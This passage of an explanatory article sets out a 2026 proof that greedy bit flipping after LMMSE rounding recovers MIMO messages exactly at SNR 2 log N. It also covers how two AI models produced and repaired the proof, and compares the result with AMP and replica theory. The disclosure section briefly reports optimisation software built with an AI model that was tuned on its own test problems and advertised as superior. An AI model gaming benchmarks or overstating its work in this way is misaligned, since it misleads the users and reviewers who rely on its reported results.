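The coarse tolerances would not be enough on their own. At ρ = 2 log N, the failure bound for a single wrong bit is 2N^(−1/80), and there are N possible sets, so the product of the two grows almost as fast as N. Raising the SNR to slightly above 160 log N would make the failure bound small enough to offset the N^k possible sets of k wrong bits, for every k. The coarse tolerances would then prove exact recovery without any division into regions, but that SNR is 80 times the ML threshold, or 19 dB more power.

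Guarantees for this kind of algorithm often involve a large unspecified constant. For example, Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm*, proved that a simple local search recovers a sparse signal from noisy Gaussian measurements if the number of measurements exceeds a critical value by a sufficiently large constant factor. To match ML detection to first order, however, the constant in the SNR has to be exactly 2.

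### Few wrong bits

The inner region contains every vector with between one and N/(log N)³ wrong bits. The coarse noise tolerance does not hold here. For a single wrong bit, the noise term is about √ρ times a standard Gaussian variable. The largest of N standard Gaussians is about √(2 log N), so at ρ = 2 log N the largest noise term is about ρ. That is nearly enough to cancel the penalty for a wrong bit, so η has to be close to 1, not 1/8.

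Since 3ε + η must stay below 1, ε has to be close to zero. Papailiopoulos chooses

ε = (log N)^(−5/4) and η = 1 − 4ε.

Then 3ε + η = 1 − ε, so flipping some wrong bit gives a gain of at least 4ερ, and the excess cost is between 12ερk and 8ρk.

| | Inner region | Outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bits, k | From 1 to N/(log N)³ | Above N/(log N)³, up to 4N/(log N)^(1/4) |
| Length tolerance, ε | (log N)^(−5/4) | 1/4 |
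| Noise tolerance, η | 1 − 4(log N)^(−5/4) | 1/8 |
| Smallest excess cost | 12ρk/(log N)^(5/4) | 2.5ρk |
| Largest excess cost | 8ρk | 5.5ρk |
| Guaranteed gain | 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4) | ρ/2 |

The noise bound is where the constant 2 matters. Fix a set of k wrong bits and a channel with the required column lengths. At ρ = 2 log N, the noise term breaks the bound only if a standard Gaussian variable exceeds, in size,

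√(2k log N · (1 − 4ε)²/(1 + ε)).

The fraction is at least 1 − 9ε. The Gaussian tail estimate then gives a failure probability of at most

(2/√(k log N)) N^(−k(1 − 9ε)),

once N is large enough. There are at most N^k/k! sets of size k. Multiplying the two makes N^k cancel against N^(−k), and what remains is

(2/(k! √(k log N))) N^(9εk).

The last factor is the cost of allowing some error in the column lengths. With ε = (log N)^(−5/4), it equals e^(9k/(log N)^(1/4)), which is below 2^k for large N. Adding up over all k gives at most

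(2/√(log N)) Σ 2^k/(k! √k),

which is less than 13/√(log N) and goes to zero.

A factorial and a factor of 1/√(log N) remain after the cancellation. The factorial appears because choosing the same k bits in a different order gives the same set, and without it the terms 2^k would grow without limit. The factor 1/√(log N) comes from the more precise form of the Gaussian tail. Without it, the proof would need a small extra margin in the SNR, as the earlier ML results did. The cancellation itself requires ρ to be at least 2 log N.

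ε can be neither too large nor too small. If it were fixed at 1%, the leftover factor would be N^(0.09k), which grows with N even for one wrong bit, and the argument would prove recovery only from about 2.2 log N upwards. If instead ε = (log N)^(−b), the leftover factor is e^(9k(log N)^(1−b)), which the factorial can absorb if b is at least 1.

But a smaller ε is harder to guarantee. For one fixed set, the squared column sum misses the tolerance with probability at most

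2 exp(−N/(8(log N)^(2b))).

The logarithm of the number of sets in the inner region is at most about 3N log log N/(log N)³. The union bound therefore requires b to be less than 3/2. Papailiopoulos sets b to 5/4, the midpoint between 1 and 3/2, for convenience.

With b = 5/4, the boundary between the regions could lie at N divided by any fixed power of log N greater than 5/2. A power of exactly 5/2 would leave slightly too many sets in the inner region for the sharp length bound. That bound would not work in the outer region because it contains far more sets.

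Both noise bounds become easier to satisfy as the SNR rises, because the limit on the noise term grows in proportion to ρ while the term itself grows only like √ρ. If the bounds hold for a particular H and w at an SNR of 2 log N, they also hold for that pair at every higher SNR. The column lengths don't depend on the SNR. Papailiopoulos does not prove the same for the rounded starting point. He bounds its failure probability separately at each SNR, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one draw succeeds at all of them.

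### From these bounds to exact recovery

The rest of the argument is deterministic and applies to every draw of H and w for which the starting point has few enough errors and all the length and noise bounds hold. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these conditions fails goes to zero. The union bound doesn't require independence, so it applies even though the starting point and the bounds depend on the same channel and noise.

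The rounded estimate has at most about a = N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, and in either region the excess cost is at most 8ρ per wrong bit. If we define the level as the excess cost divided by ρa, the search therefore starts at or below level 8.

The controlled range ends at 4a wrong bits. In the outer region, each wrong bit adds at least 2.5ρ to the excess cost, so every vector with 4a wrong bits is at level 10 or higher. Rounding a up to a whole number still leaves a gap, because 8(a + 1) is less than 10a when a exceeds 4.

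Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by exactly one, so the search can't leave the range without first landing on its edge. It never reaches the edge, because each flip lowers the cost function and the search starts at a lower value than any vector on the edge. The number of wrong bits may increase along the way, as in the three-bit example, but by the same bounds it can't exceed about 3.2a.

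This is why Papailiopoulos controls a range four times as large as the starting error. If the range ended at 3a, the edge would be guaranteed only to lie above level 7.5, and the argument would not rule out an escape. (He could have used a smaller range with a little more care. A start in the outer region is actually below level 5.5, and a start in the inner region is lower still when N is large.)

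The barrier also depends on flipping one bit at a time. A search that changed many bits together could jump past it to vectors that the bounds don't cover. Without a good starting point, the search couldn't be expected to begin inside the barrier, because a random vector has about N/2 wrong bits, which is outside the controlled range for large N.

Whenever the search is at a wrong vector inside the range, some flip has a gain of at least 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4). At ρ = 2 log N, this is 8/(log N)^(1/4), which shrinks as N grows but remains far above the stopping threshold of 1/N. The search can therefore stop at a wrong vector inside the range only if it reaches its limit on the number of flips.

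This step relies on the bounds holding for all error sets at once. If they failed for even a few sets, the search could move towards the corresponding vectors, because it favours low objective values, and a vector's objective value is unusually low when its noise term nearly cancels its penalty.

The search must stop once it reaches the truth. Every neighbour of the truth has one wrong bit, so its excess cost is positive by the inner bound. All N gains are therefore negative, and the detector returns the correct message.

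It remains to count the flips. The search starts with an excess cost of at most about 8ρN/(log N)^(1/4), and every flip from a wrong vector reduces it by at least 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4). Inside the controlled range, the excess cost of a wrong vector is always positive, so the search can't use up more than it started with. Dividing the first number by the second gives at most about

2N log N

flips before the search reaches the truth. The SNR cancels, so a stronger signal does not raise this bound. Allowing for rounding up, Papailiopoulos proves that fewer than 4N log N flips are enough. The detector's limit, 4N⌈log₂ N⌉, is higher because a base-2 logarithm is about 1.44 times the natural one. For N = 1,024, the formulas give about 28,400 flips and a limit of 40,960.

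The proof needs the rule of choosing the largest gain only to bound the number of flips. If the detector accepted any flip that lowered the cost by at least 1/N, it still could not leave the range or stop at a wrong vector. But the proof could then guarantee a decrease of only 1/N per flip, and at ρ = 2 log N the starting excess cost would allow about 16N²(log N)^(3/4) flips. This number is polynomial but far above the detector's limit, so the proof could no longer show that the search finishes within that limit.

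## How GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 produced the proof, and how it was checked

Papailiopoulos went from the question to a finished proof in seven days. The fullest account of that week is 量子位's report of 9 August 2026. It retells his own description, so its details come from one participant and are less certain than what he states in the paper.

### Two complete arguments

Papailiopoulos gave both models the problem he had failed to solve as a first-year PhD student in 2009. Each soon returned what it presented as a complete proof of exact recovery at an SNR of 2 log N, but the proofs were for different detectors. GPT-5.6 used approximate message passing (AMP), a family of fast iterative estimators whose analysis he had never mastered. Claude Fable 5 used LMMSE rounding followed by greedy bit flipping.

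Part of the problem was choosing a detector, and 量子位 reports that Fable 5 chose the one in the theorem. We don't have the prompts, so we can't tell whether the person prompting it had hinted at that choice.

Papailiopoulos chose Fable 5's route. 量子位 doesn't give his reasons, but he would have had trouble checking a proof built on AMP, whereas anyone who knows linear algebra can follow the steps of the bit-flipping detector. In September, he wrote that one natural AMP proof would have to show that the chance of error in each bit is much smaller than 1/N, while the SNR rises with N and the number of iterations might also grow. He knew of no published argument that did this. His discussion of AMP in the paper doesn't mention GPT-5.6's attempt, so whether that attempt was correct remains an open question.

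Fable 5's proof had gaps, and Papailiopoulos gave it to GPT-5.6 to check and repair. It would be useful to know what the gaps were, because a model could easily have repeated the mistake in the 2008 argument for nearly the same detector.

### Making the proof readable

GPT-5.6 fixed the gaps, but produced what 量子位 calls a "wall of symbols". Variables referred to other variables, which referred to still more, and the proof relied on tools from matrix analysis that Papailiopoulos didn't understand. He had a proof that might well be correct, but he couldn't confirm it himself.

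He spent the next few days asking each model to simplify the other's version. They could change anything as long as he could follow the result and the proof still worked at 2 log N.

That condition ruled out the easiest simplification, which was to use the coarse bounds for every set of wrong bits and accept a much higher SNR. Without it, a model asked only to simplify the proof could have removed the part that was new.

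The published proof uses simple tools. For example, it bounds the linear estimate's error by removing one row at a time instead of relying on sharper results about random matrices, which have long proofs of their own. Papailiopoulos may have reached this version by cutting more advanced tools, but we would need the earlier drafts to confirm that.

By the end of the week he had a proof he could check by hand, line by line, and he said he had checked all of it. The proof is on pages 13 to 42 of the September paper, where he introduces each lemma with the question it answers.

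量子位's August account differs from the September proof on one technical point. In the August account, each flip is guaranteed to lower the cost by at least a fixed positive amount, however large N is. In the September proof, the guaranteed decrease at ρ = 2 log N slowly shrinks to zero as N grows. The outlet may have misread the argument, or Papailiopoulos may have changed it in between. Both versions bound the number of flips by a constant times N log N.

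### Authorship and help from other people

In the paper's footnote, Papailiopoulos credits the models with proving the results and writing the first draft of the manuscript. He says he posed the problem, directed several rounds of simplification, verified all the mathematics and edited the text. He also takes full responsibility for the content. The usual argument for listing only people as authors is that an author must answer for any errors.

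The University of Wisconsin-Madison's press clip describes the division of work a little differently, with the models helping to "develop and verify possible solutions". This fits the middle of the week, when GPT-5.6 checked Fable 5's argument. He says he did the final verification himself.

After the announcement, Andrea Montanari, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová commented publicly, and he credits them with sharpening his comparison of the theorem with AMP, with formulas from statistical physics and with ℤ₂ synchronization, the related problem of recovering hidden signs from noisy measurements of their pairwise products. The paper cites an article that Krzakala posted on X on 9 August.

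David Tse offered historical perspective and stressed that the problem is uncoded, a limit Papailiopoulos states on the paper's second page. Mahdi Soltanolkotabi discussed the difference between a guarantee for one fixed signal and a guarantee for all signals at once, which the paper addresses in a note after the main theorem. Christos Thrampoulidis discussed box relaxation, the closest earlier result. Babak Hassibi asked about extensions and about the Monte Carlo methods he had studied with Papailiopoulos years before.

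In the acknowledgements, Papailiopoulos thanks Kangwook Lee, Jason D. Lee and Samet Oymak for "early conversations and encouragement". The acknowledgements give few dates, so some of these conversations may have taken place before the announcement. Jy-yong Sohn read an early draft, which is the closest thing to an outside check mentioned there. Papailiopoulos doesn't thank anyone for verifying the proof.

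### Why he declined Lean

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, could also have verified each step of the proof, but somebody would first have had to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean, and the translation could have contained mistakes. 量子位 reports that Papailiopoulos turned this option down because he doesn't know Lean and couldn't have checked the translation.

This is a good reason to worry about the theorem's statement, but a weaker reason to worry about its proof. If Lean accepts a proof without extra assumptions, nobody has to read the individual steps, but someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to check that Lean has verified the intended theorem. For the recovery guarantee, these cover the Gaussian channel and noise, the detector, the probability of error and the limit as N grows, and would probably fit on a few pages.

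Mistakes in translating the theorem into Lean can be serious and easy to miss. The theorem concerns one detector that works for every message. If the translator reversed the order and wrote that for every message there is a detector that recovers it, Lean would accept a proof of that statement. But the statement is trivially true, because a detector can ignore the antennas and always return that message.

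The formal statement could also mishandle the SNR, ρ. The theorem lets ρ rise with N. If the formal version instead fixed ρ and then let N grow, the condition ρ ≥ 2 log N would eventually fail. The statement would then be vacuously true for large N, and again easy to prove.

Papailiopoulos couldn't have caught such errors on his own, but a colleague who reads Lean could have checked those few pages. A formal proof that the detector returns the right message doesn't establish its running time. For that, the translator would also have to define what counts as an operation and prove that the detector uses O(N³) of them.

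In return, Lean would have caught mistakes that a careful reader can miss. Close to the true message, the proof's tolerances for the column lengths and the noise leave a margin that shrinks to zero as N grows, so a wrong constant in one of these bounds could break the argument at an SNR of 2 log N but not at a higher one.

Lean would have accepted the "wall of symbols" as well as the readable version if the proof was correct, so Papailiopoulos could in principle have stopped halfway through the week with a certified proof that he didn't understand.

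Something similar happened in November with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had proved it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", came to more than 250,000 pages.

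Papailiopoulos instead chose readability over formal verification. Other specialists can check thirty pages of standard mathematics, teach them and adapt them to other channels, but confidence in the proof depends on people reading it carefully. He could have had both, since a short proof is also easier to formalise than a long one. The September paper's table of contents lists no formal version, and in the footnote he offers only his own verification.

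### Disclosure and method

Papailiopoulos says openly that models proved the theorem, but he gives much less information about how they did it. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts argued in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* (November 2026) that authors need to report both.

She opens with optimisation software that its creator built with an AI model and advertised as better than established programs. He had tuned it on the problems he used to test it, and comments in the code showed that the model had consulted the competing programs. However, she mainly criticises good work. She has seen colleagues use models to solve problems in their own field and write up the results clearly, with proper citations, and she thinks many of these papers still fall short.

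Mathematicians have traditionally left out methods sections because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, thinking and discussing. Huiberts argues that this changed once a model could do a large part of the work. Naming the model and the lemmas it proved is, in her words, "distributing credit, not a description of methods". She wants a full methods section, which could easily take up a page. She compares the models to an astronomer's telescope, which astronomers have to study to learn about the planets.

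She wrote two months after the MIMO paper appeared and doesn't mention it, but her six examples of what to report are a useful test of the paper.

| What Huiberts wants authors to report | Papailiopoulos's footnote | 量子位's account |
|---|---|---|
| Models tried, number of sessions, share that found the key ideas | Names two models | One complete argument from each; no number of sessions |
| Time, tokens and cost | Not given | Seven days; no tokens or cost |
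| Prompts, hints and papers supplied | He posed the problem and directed the simplification | Each model simplified the other's argument while keeping 2 log N; no wording |
| Where the model said its ideas came from, and whether that was true | Not given | Not given |
| Unnecessary details and missing steps in the output | Not given | Gaps in Fable 5's proof and an unreadable repair; no specifics |
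| Raw transcripts | Not given | Not given |

The paper's table of contents lists no section on the use of AI, so the footnote is the main disclosure. The footnote would still meet most of the requirements in the template for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field. According to Huiberts, the template requires authors to name the tool, briefly describe its use, list the sections it affected and confirm that they verified the content. She criticises the organisers for calling this "AI methodology".

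These omissions matter to anyone who wants to learn from this case how to use models for mathematics, or how good the models are. They don't make the theorem less certain, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or how many attempts came before.

Papailiopoulos traces bit-flipping detectors back to the 1990s and compares his two-stage method with earlier work on finding communities in networks and filling in missing matrix entries. This history doesn't explain how Fable 5 reached the ideas, which is the most interesting missing detail. It may have known the flawed 2008 argument and set out to repair it, carried over the network method, or worked out the combination from the problem itself, and these would be quite different achievements.

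Outsiders can't easily settle this by rerunning the experiment, because now that the paper is public, a new model may have learned the proof in training or may find it online. Huiberts makes this point about AI-assisted proofs in general, and it is her best argument for asking authors to keep records as they work. She cites Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams as good examples. Each gave a detailed account after a result on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. She notes that even they left this information out of the paper.

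### How much one success reveals about the models

If the proof is correct, this one case shows that by August 2026 GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 could together prove a research-level theorem for which specialists knew of no published proof. It also shows that one model could find and repair gaps in another's argument well enough to satisfy an expert who later checked the result.

AI models also produced other mathematical results that summer, with less human work. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about covering every link of a network exactly twice with closed loops. The main prompting trick was telling the model not to give up. GPT-5.6 Pro found a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about routing shipments through a network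 when each one must follow a single path. In July, Nikitas (2026) reported in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* that this took four short prompts.

The MIMO proof took seven days, longer than these cases, but the models produced their first arguments quickly. Papailiopoulos spent most of the week getting a proof he could understand, so the total is a poor measure of how long the models needed to find the idea. A counterexample is often easier to check than a long proof, so it can save the human much of this work.

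The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi divided the work differently when they used Claude on a problem they had been stuck on. The problem concerned jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly turns rigid. Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that Claude's first proof had many errors but its approach looked promising, and the two physicists developed it into a surprisingly simple solution. In the MIMO case, a second model made the repairs, and the human expert chose the route, insisted on a readable proof and checked it.

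How much that expertise contributed is hard to judge. Papailiopoulos had worked on the problem before and knew that 2 log N was the number to preserve. Someone without his background might have received the same two arguments with little basis for choosing between them, and might have accepted a simplification that gave up the threshold. *US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem* (Sakthivel, 2026) paraphrases remarks Papailiopoulos made on X, in which he attributed the breakthrough to asking a question that few researchers were still pursuing and recognising that AI could help with it.

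We also can't estimate the models' success rate from one proof. Suppose a model can solve 1% of the open problems that experts give it. If 100 experts each try one problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a proof, and the public may never hear about the failed attempts. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many problems people tried, including any that Papailiopoulos gave the models without success.

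For the same reason, this case doesn't show which model is better. Fable 5 supplied the approach and GPT-5.6 repaired it, but Papailiopoulos set aside GPT-5.6's own approach, and his published account doesn't show that it failed.

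## Was the answer already known?

Andrea Montanari, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová commented publicly on how the result relates to approximate message passing (AMP) and to formulas from statistical physics. Papailiopoulos thanks the three together and doesn't say who made which point. He cites Krzakala's article, *MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed*, for its discussion of an existing prediction of the 2 log N threshold and how that prediction relates to recovering every bit.

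All three helped build the theory. Montanari introduced AMP in 2009 with David Donoho and Arian Maleki, and in 2011 he and Mohsen Bayati proved the theorem that predicts its average accuracy. Krzakala co-wrote a 2020 proof of the physics formulas for problems of this kind, and he and Zdeborová co-wrote with others a related 2019 paper on a wider class of models. These published theorems alone support a serious argument that little was new in August.

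### How AMP detects the bits

Dividing the measurements by √ρ turns the channel model into

ỹ = A x* + noise,

where A is H/√N and the noise has variance 1/ρ. AMP keeps a guess for each bit, a number between −1 and 1, and starts with every guess at zero. On pass t it computes

z_t = ỹ − A x_t + c_t z_{t−1}

r_t = x_t + Aᵀz_t

x_{t+1} = tanh(s_t r_t).

The first line computes the part of the measurements that the current guesses x_t don't explain. The second uses that remainder to correct each guess. The third maps each corrected guess to a value between −1 and 1. This value is closer to −1 or 1 when s_t, which measures how reliable the corrected guesses are, is larger. After the last pass, the detector keeps the signs of r_t.

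The extra term c_t z_{t−1} is the Onsager correction. The coefficient c_t is s_{t−1} times the average of 1 minus the squared guesses, and it is zero on the first pass. *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model* (2026) explains that the term compensates for correlations that arise because the algorithm reuses the same matrix. With the correction, each entry of r_t in a large system behaves like the true bit plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/s_t. This reduces the N-dimensional problem to N copies of a one-bit problem with effective SNR s_t.

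State evolution is the recursion for this number:

1/s_{t+1} = 1/ρ + mmse(s_t).

Here mmse(s) is the smallest possible average squared error when estimating a single ±1 bit from a reading with SNR s. The term 1/ρ is the receiver's noise, and mmse(s_t) is the interference from the other bits, which shrinks as the detector's estimates of them improve. On the first pass the detector has no information about those bits, so the interference is 1.

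For N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N, or 13.9, the recursion gives these values:

| Pass | Effective SNR | Share of wrong bits | Expected wrong bits out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 17% | 171 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 8.8% | 90 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 4.0% | 41 |
| 4 | 5.18 | 1.1% | 12 |
| 5 | 9.37 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 0.014% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 13.8 | 0.010% | 0.10 |

Rounding the LMMSE estimate leaves about 36 wrong bits at this size. AMP leaves fewer from the fourth pass on, because its tanh step uses the fact that every bit is +1 or −1.

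By the seventh pass the interference is almost gone. The effective SNR is nearly ρ, so each bit is wrong with probability about Q(√ρ), as it would be if all the other bits were known. Setting N Q(√ρ) equal to 1 gives ρ = 2 log N − log log N + O(1). Counting the better neighbours of the transmitted vector gives the same result, including the log log N term.

### The replica method

Physicists had reached the same one-bit description before AMP existed. The lecture slides *The Decoupling Principle* (Müller, 2026) expand the function that ML detection minimizes into products of pairs of bits plus terms with a single bit. This has the same form as the energy of a magnet whose atoms can each point up or down, with H setting how strongly each pair interacts. The magnet's lowest-energy state is the ML solution.

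To find the typical properties of such a system, physicists need the average of log Z over the channel and noise, where Z is the sum of e^(−f(x)/2) over all 2^N candidates. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging a whole-number power of Z is much easier, because Z^n describes n copies of the system, called replicas, that share the same H and w. The replica method links the two through

average of log Z = limit as n → 0 of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n.

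In the replica method, one derives a formula for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then applies it as n goes to zero. A formula derived for whole numbers is not generally guaranteed to hold in that limit. The simplest version also assumes that all the replicas look alike, a property called replica symmetry. The method has nevertheless become popular outside physics. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) introduces it as a way to analyse optimisation problems that depend on data.

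AMP is closely related. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning*, a set of lecture notes from 2023, derives it from the cavity method, which involves removing one variable from the system and calculating how the others would act on it. State evolution and the replica calculation lead to the same equations.

### The case that little was new

The model is standard. If the bits are independent coin flips, the model is the square case of Gaussian random linear estimation, the problem AMP's founders studied. It is also uncoded CDMA with as many users as measurements. Toshiyuki Tanaka applied the replica method to CDMA in 2002, and Dongning Guo and Sergio Verdú extended the analysis in 2005. The new theorem covers every fixed message instead of random bits, but by symmetry that is no harder.

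Mathematicians had also proved the formulas for the average error. In 2020 Jean Barbier, Nicolas Macris, Mohamad Dia and Krzakala proved them for signals with a finite set of possible values, and Galen Reeves and Henry Pfister had published related results in 2019. The 2020 theorem applies only when the replica calculation produces a function of one variable with at most three stationary points.

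AMP reaches this optimal average error outside the hard phase, a range of SNRs in which the measurements contain enough information for a good estimate but AMP gets stuck at a poor one. The table above shows no sign of a hard phase at ρ = 13.9, since the recursion starts with no information and climbs without getting stuck. A higher SNR makes every step larger, so AMP does not get stuck at higher SNRs either.

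Each AMP pass takes about 2N² multiplications, so seven passes at N = 1,024 take about 15 million, against roughly a billion for the linear algebra in the 2026 detector. On this argument, the field already had a faster polynomial-time detector for the same model, a rigorous account of its error and a calculation that turned that error into 2 log N.

Papailiopoulos grants nearly all of this. He calls the earlier prediction "genuine prior understanding, not merely a formal analogy", but he disputes the last step, from a small average error to no errors at all.

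### Why average error isn't enough

The state-evolution theorems hold the SNR and the number of passes fixed while N grows. At ρ = 10, for example, AMP's error rate settles at about 0.09% of bits. At any fixed SNR, the chance of recovering the whole message goes to zero as N grows. The theorems therefore describe a setting in which full recovery, the event Papailiopoulos cares about, almost never happens.

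To reach the threshold, ρ has to rise with N, and the formulas have to stay accurate as it does. For a million bits with ρ at 2 log N, the predicted share of wrong bits is 7 in 100 million. The fixed-SNR theorems show only that the actual share approaches the predicted one as N grows. They don't bound the difference at a given N. If the difference were 1/√N, a common size for random fluctuations in an average, there could be 1,000 wrong bits in a million.

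The same objection applies to LAMA, the best-known version of AMP for MIMO. Charles Jeon, Ramina Ghods, Maleki and Christoph Studer analysed it in 2018 and found conditions under which it has the lowest possible error rate for individual symbols in large systems. Their conditions and error rates also assume fixed parameters.

This is a real gap in the argument, and specialists in AMP make the same distinction. *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model*, an October paper on a different model, warns readers in its review of earlier results not to confuse guarantees on mean squared error with exact recovery of signs.

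The older theorems could, however, supply the first half of a proof. The receiver could add noise to a copy of its measurements until the SNR is 16, whatever N is. The fixed-SNR theorems would then apply to the copy, and a fixed number of AMP passes would leave about 0.003% of the bits wrong. From there, the receiver could return to the original measurements and flip bits. For very large N, the coarse bounds in the 2026 proof hold for every error set of up to 0.04% of the bits, so the search still couldn't escape or get stuck.

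AMP could therefore replace LMMSE rounding without any new theory about AMP. Nothing in the older theorems can replace the second stage, which removes the last errors and contains most of the new mathematics.

### What a proof with AMP alone would need

The most direct way to prove that AMP recovers every bit without any bit flipping would be to apply the union bound to the N coordinates. This would require each coordinate's error probability to be much smaller than 1/N.

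State evolution treats the noise on each bit as Gaussian, which is only an approximation. For a million bits, the relevant tail has probability 7 × 10^(−8). Knowing the distribution to within 0.1% would help predict the average error, but not the probability of so rare an event.

The proof would also have to get the variance of that noise right for every bit, though with less precision. At N = 1,000,000, an effective SNR 18% below the predicted value would raise the expected number of wrong bits from 0.07 to about one. But the permitted error shrinks as N grows, roughly like log log N/(2 log N).

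The number of passes may also grow with N, though state evolution suggests that it barely does. Once the effective SNR is well above 1, the interference falls exponentially as that SNR increases, and about six passes are enough even at ρ = 1,000,000. A proof would still have to show that the algorithm follows the state evolution recursion when both the SNR and the number of passes change with N.

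Some of the tools already existed. In 2025 Zhigang Bao, Qiyang Han and Xiaocong Xu published a description of AMP that follows individual coordinates at finite N. It uses the same leave-one-out idea as the trace bound in the 2026 proof. Papailiopoulos thinks their description could lead to a different proof.

Other recent work analyzes longer runs of the algorithm. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) studies how to recover a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. Its main induction covers up to a constant times √n/(log n)³ iterations, where n measures the size of the problem. Its error bounds fail with probability at most of order n^(−12), far below the 1/N scale that MIMO detection requires. But the bounds would have to be derived again for the MIMO model, and they are useful only for very large systems. At n = 1,000,000,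 √n/(log n)³ is about 0.4, which is less than one iteration unless the constant is large.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that AMP recovers every bit at 2 log N.

### Could the theorem exist under another name?

The same equations appear in several fields, so somebody might already have proved the result using another field's terms. Papailiopoulos checks the most similar earlier results in an appendix.

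One of them is a family of error-correcting codes called sparse superposition codes. The sender divides the columns of a Gaussian matrix into sections of B columns, chooses one column from each section, possibly with a minus sign, and transmits their sum. When B = 1, only the signs carry information, which is the MIMO problem. But Antony Joseph and Andrew Barron's 2012 reliability theorem requires B to grow as a power of the number of sections, so it excludes this case. In 2024 Xiaoqi Liu, Kuan Hsieh and Ramji Venkataramanan analysed AMP for a system that includes the MIMO model as a special case. Their theorem gives average error rates for a fixed number of iterations and fixed system parameters.

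The answer may also have been known from work on regression. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, detection means finding which of N variables affect N observations. When a message has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, half of the variables affect the observations.

Most theorems about exact recovery in regression assume that few variables matter or that there are many observations. Arya Mazumdar and Neha Sangwan published a polynomial-time guarantee in 2025 that needs on the order of N log N observations when half of the variables matter. For N = 1,024, N log N is about 7,100, roughly seven times the number of observations the MIMO receiver has. A 2021 method by David Gamarnik, Eren Kızıldağ and Ilias Zadik works with as few observations as the MIMO problem provides, but its proof then tolerates only exponentially small noise. When the matrix entries are scaled to have variance 1, the noise in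 the MIMO problem has standard deviation √(N/ρ), which is 8.6 for 1,024 antennas at the threshold.

The 2026 result is not a special case of any of these theorems. An obscure paper could still contain an earlier proof, but the comparison covers the fields where one would most likely have appeared.

### Rough recovery followed by correction

The two-stage design also has well-known precedents. Raghunandan Keshavan, Montanari and Sewoong Oh used it in 2010 to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and Abbe, Bandeira and Hall later used it to find communities in networks.

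The two-stage method remains in common use. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) treats a problem in which each equation gives the product of k unknown signs and some equations are wrong. Its algorithm finds an assignment that is mostly right, then corrects it one sign at a time, and a union bound combines the failure probabilities. The correction stage uses n^1.1 equations that the first stage did not use, about 4 million for a million unknowns. Because these equations are independent of the first stage's result, the proof for the correction stage is short. A square MIMO system has no spare measurements to set aside for a separate correction stage.

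The most similar problem is ℤ₂ synchronization. In its usual scaling, the measurement for a pair of hidden signs x_i and x_j is λx_i x_j/N plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/N. If every sign except x_i is known, the receiver can multiply each measurement involving x_i by the other sign in the pair and add the results. The sum is about λx_i plus noise of variance 1, so the receiver gets x_i wrong with probability Q(λ). Setting N Q(λ) equal to 1 gives λ² = 2 log N to first order, which is the same threshold as in MIMO detection with λ² in place of ρ.

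Researchers already knew that fast algorithms can match the best possible threshold in similar problems. Bruce Hajek, Yihong Wu and Jiaming Xu showed this in 2016 for finding communities in networks, using a semidefinite relaxation without a separate correction stage. Papailiopoulos cites a 2020 paper by Yingjie Fei and Yudong Chen for the corresponding result in synchronization. In 2023, Gen Li, Wei Fan and Yuting Wei published finite-sample theory for AMP in the synchronization model. An expert could reasonably have expected MIMO detection to behave the same way.

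The proofs don't carry over directly. In synchronization, the penalty for a given set of wrong signs is known in advance and only the noise is random, whereas in MIMO detection the penalty is random too, because the columns of H can partly cancel. Even the simplest summary of the MIMO data, Hᵀy, mixes each bit with interference from all the others, and the matrix that creates this interference also shapes the noise.

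### How much of it was new

In August, 量子位 correctly described the algorithm as an old method that engineers already used but nobody had rigorously proved. The stopping rule and the limit on flips are small changes that make the running time provable.

The threshold was mostly known from earlier work on ML detection, and the AMP and replica formulas give the same value, including its first correction. Papailiopoulos added the converse, a proof that detection fails below the threshold.

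He doesn't claim the proof's general plan, a rough start followed by a local clean-up, as his own. Leave-one-out arguments and union bounds are also standard. The proof is original in how it combines them into bounds that hold for every set of errors at once and keep the constant at 2. This is a modest technical novelty, but the 2008 argument for nearly the same detector lacked it.

The theorem itself appears to be new. The paper's claim to priority is qualified with "to our knowledge", and a literature search can miss things. But the September version came out after Montanari, Krzakala and Zdeborová had commented, and few people would be more likely to know of an earlier proof. Their having commented doesn't mean they consider the result important. The September version cites their theorems at length, none of which guarantees exact recovery when the SNR grows with N. Existing theory had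 made the answer easy to guess, so the achievement was to prove something that specialists had good reason to believe.

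## What the theorem says about real receivers

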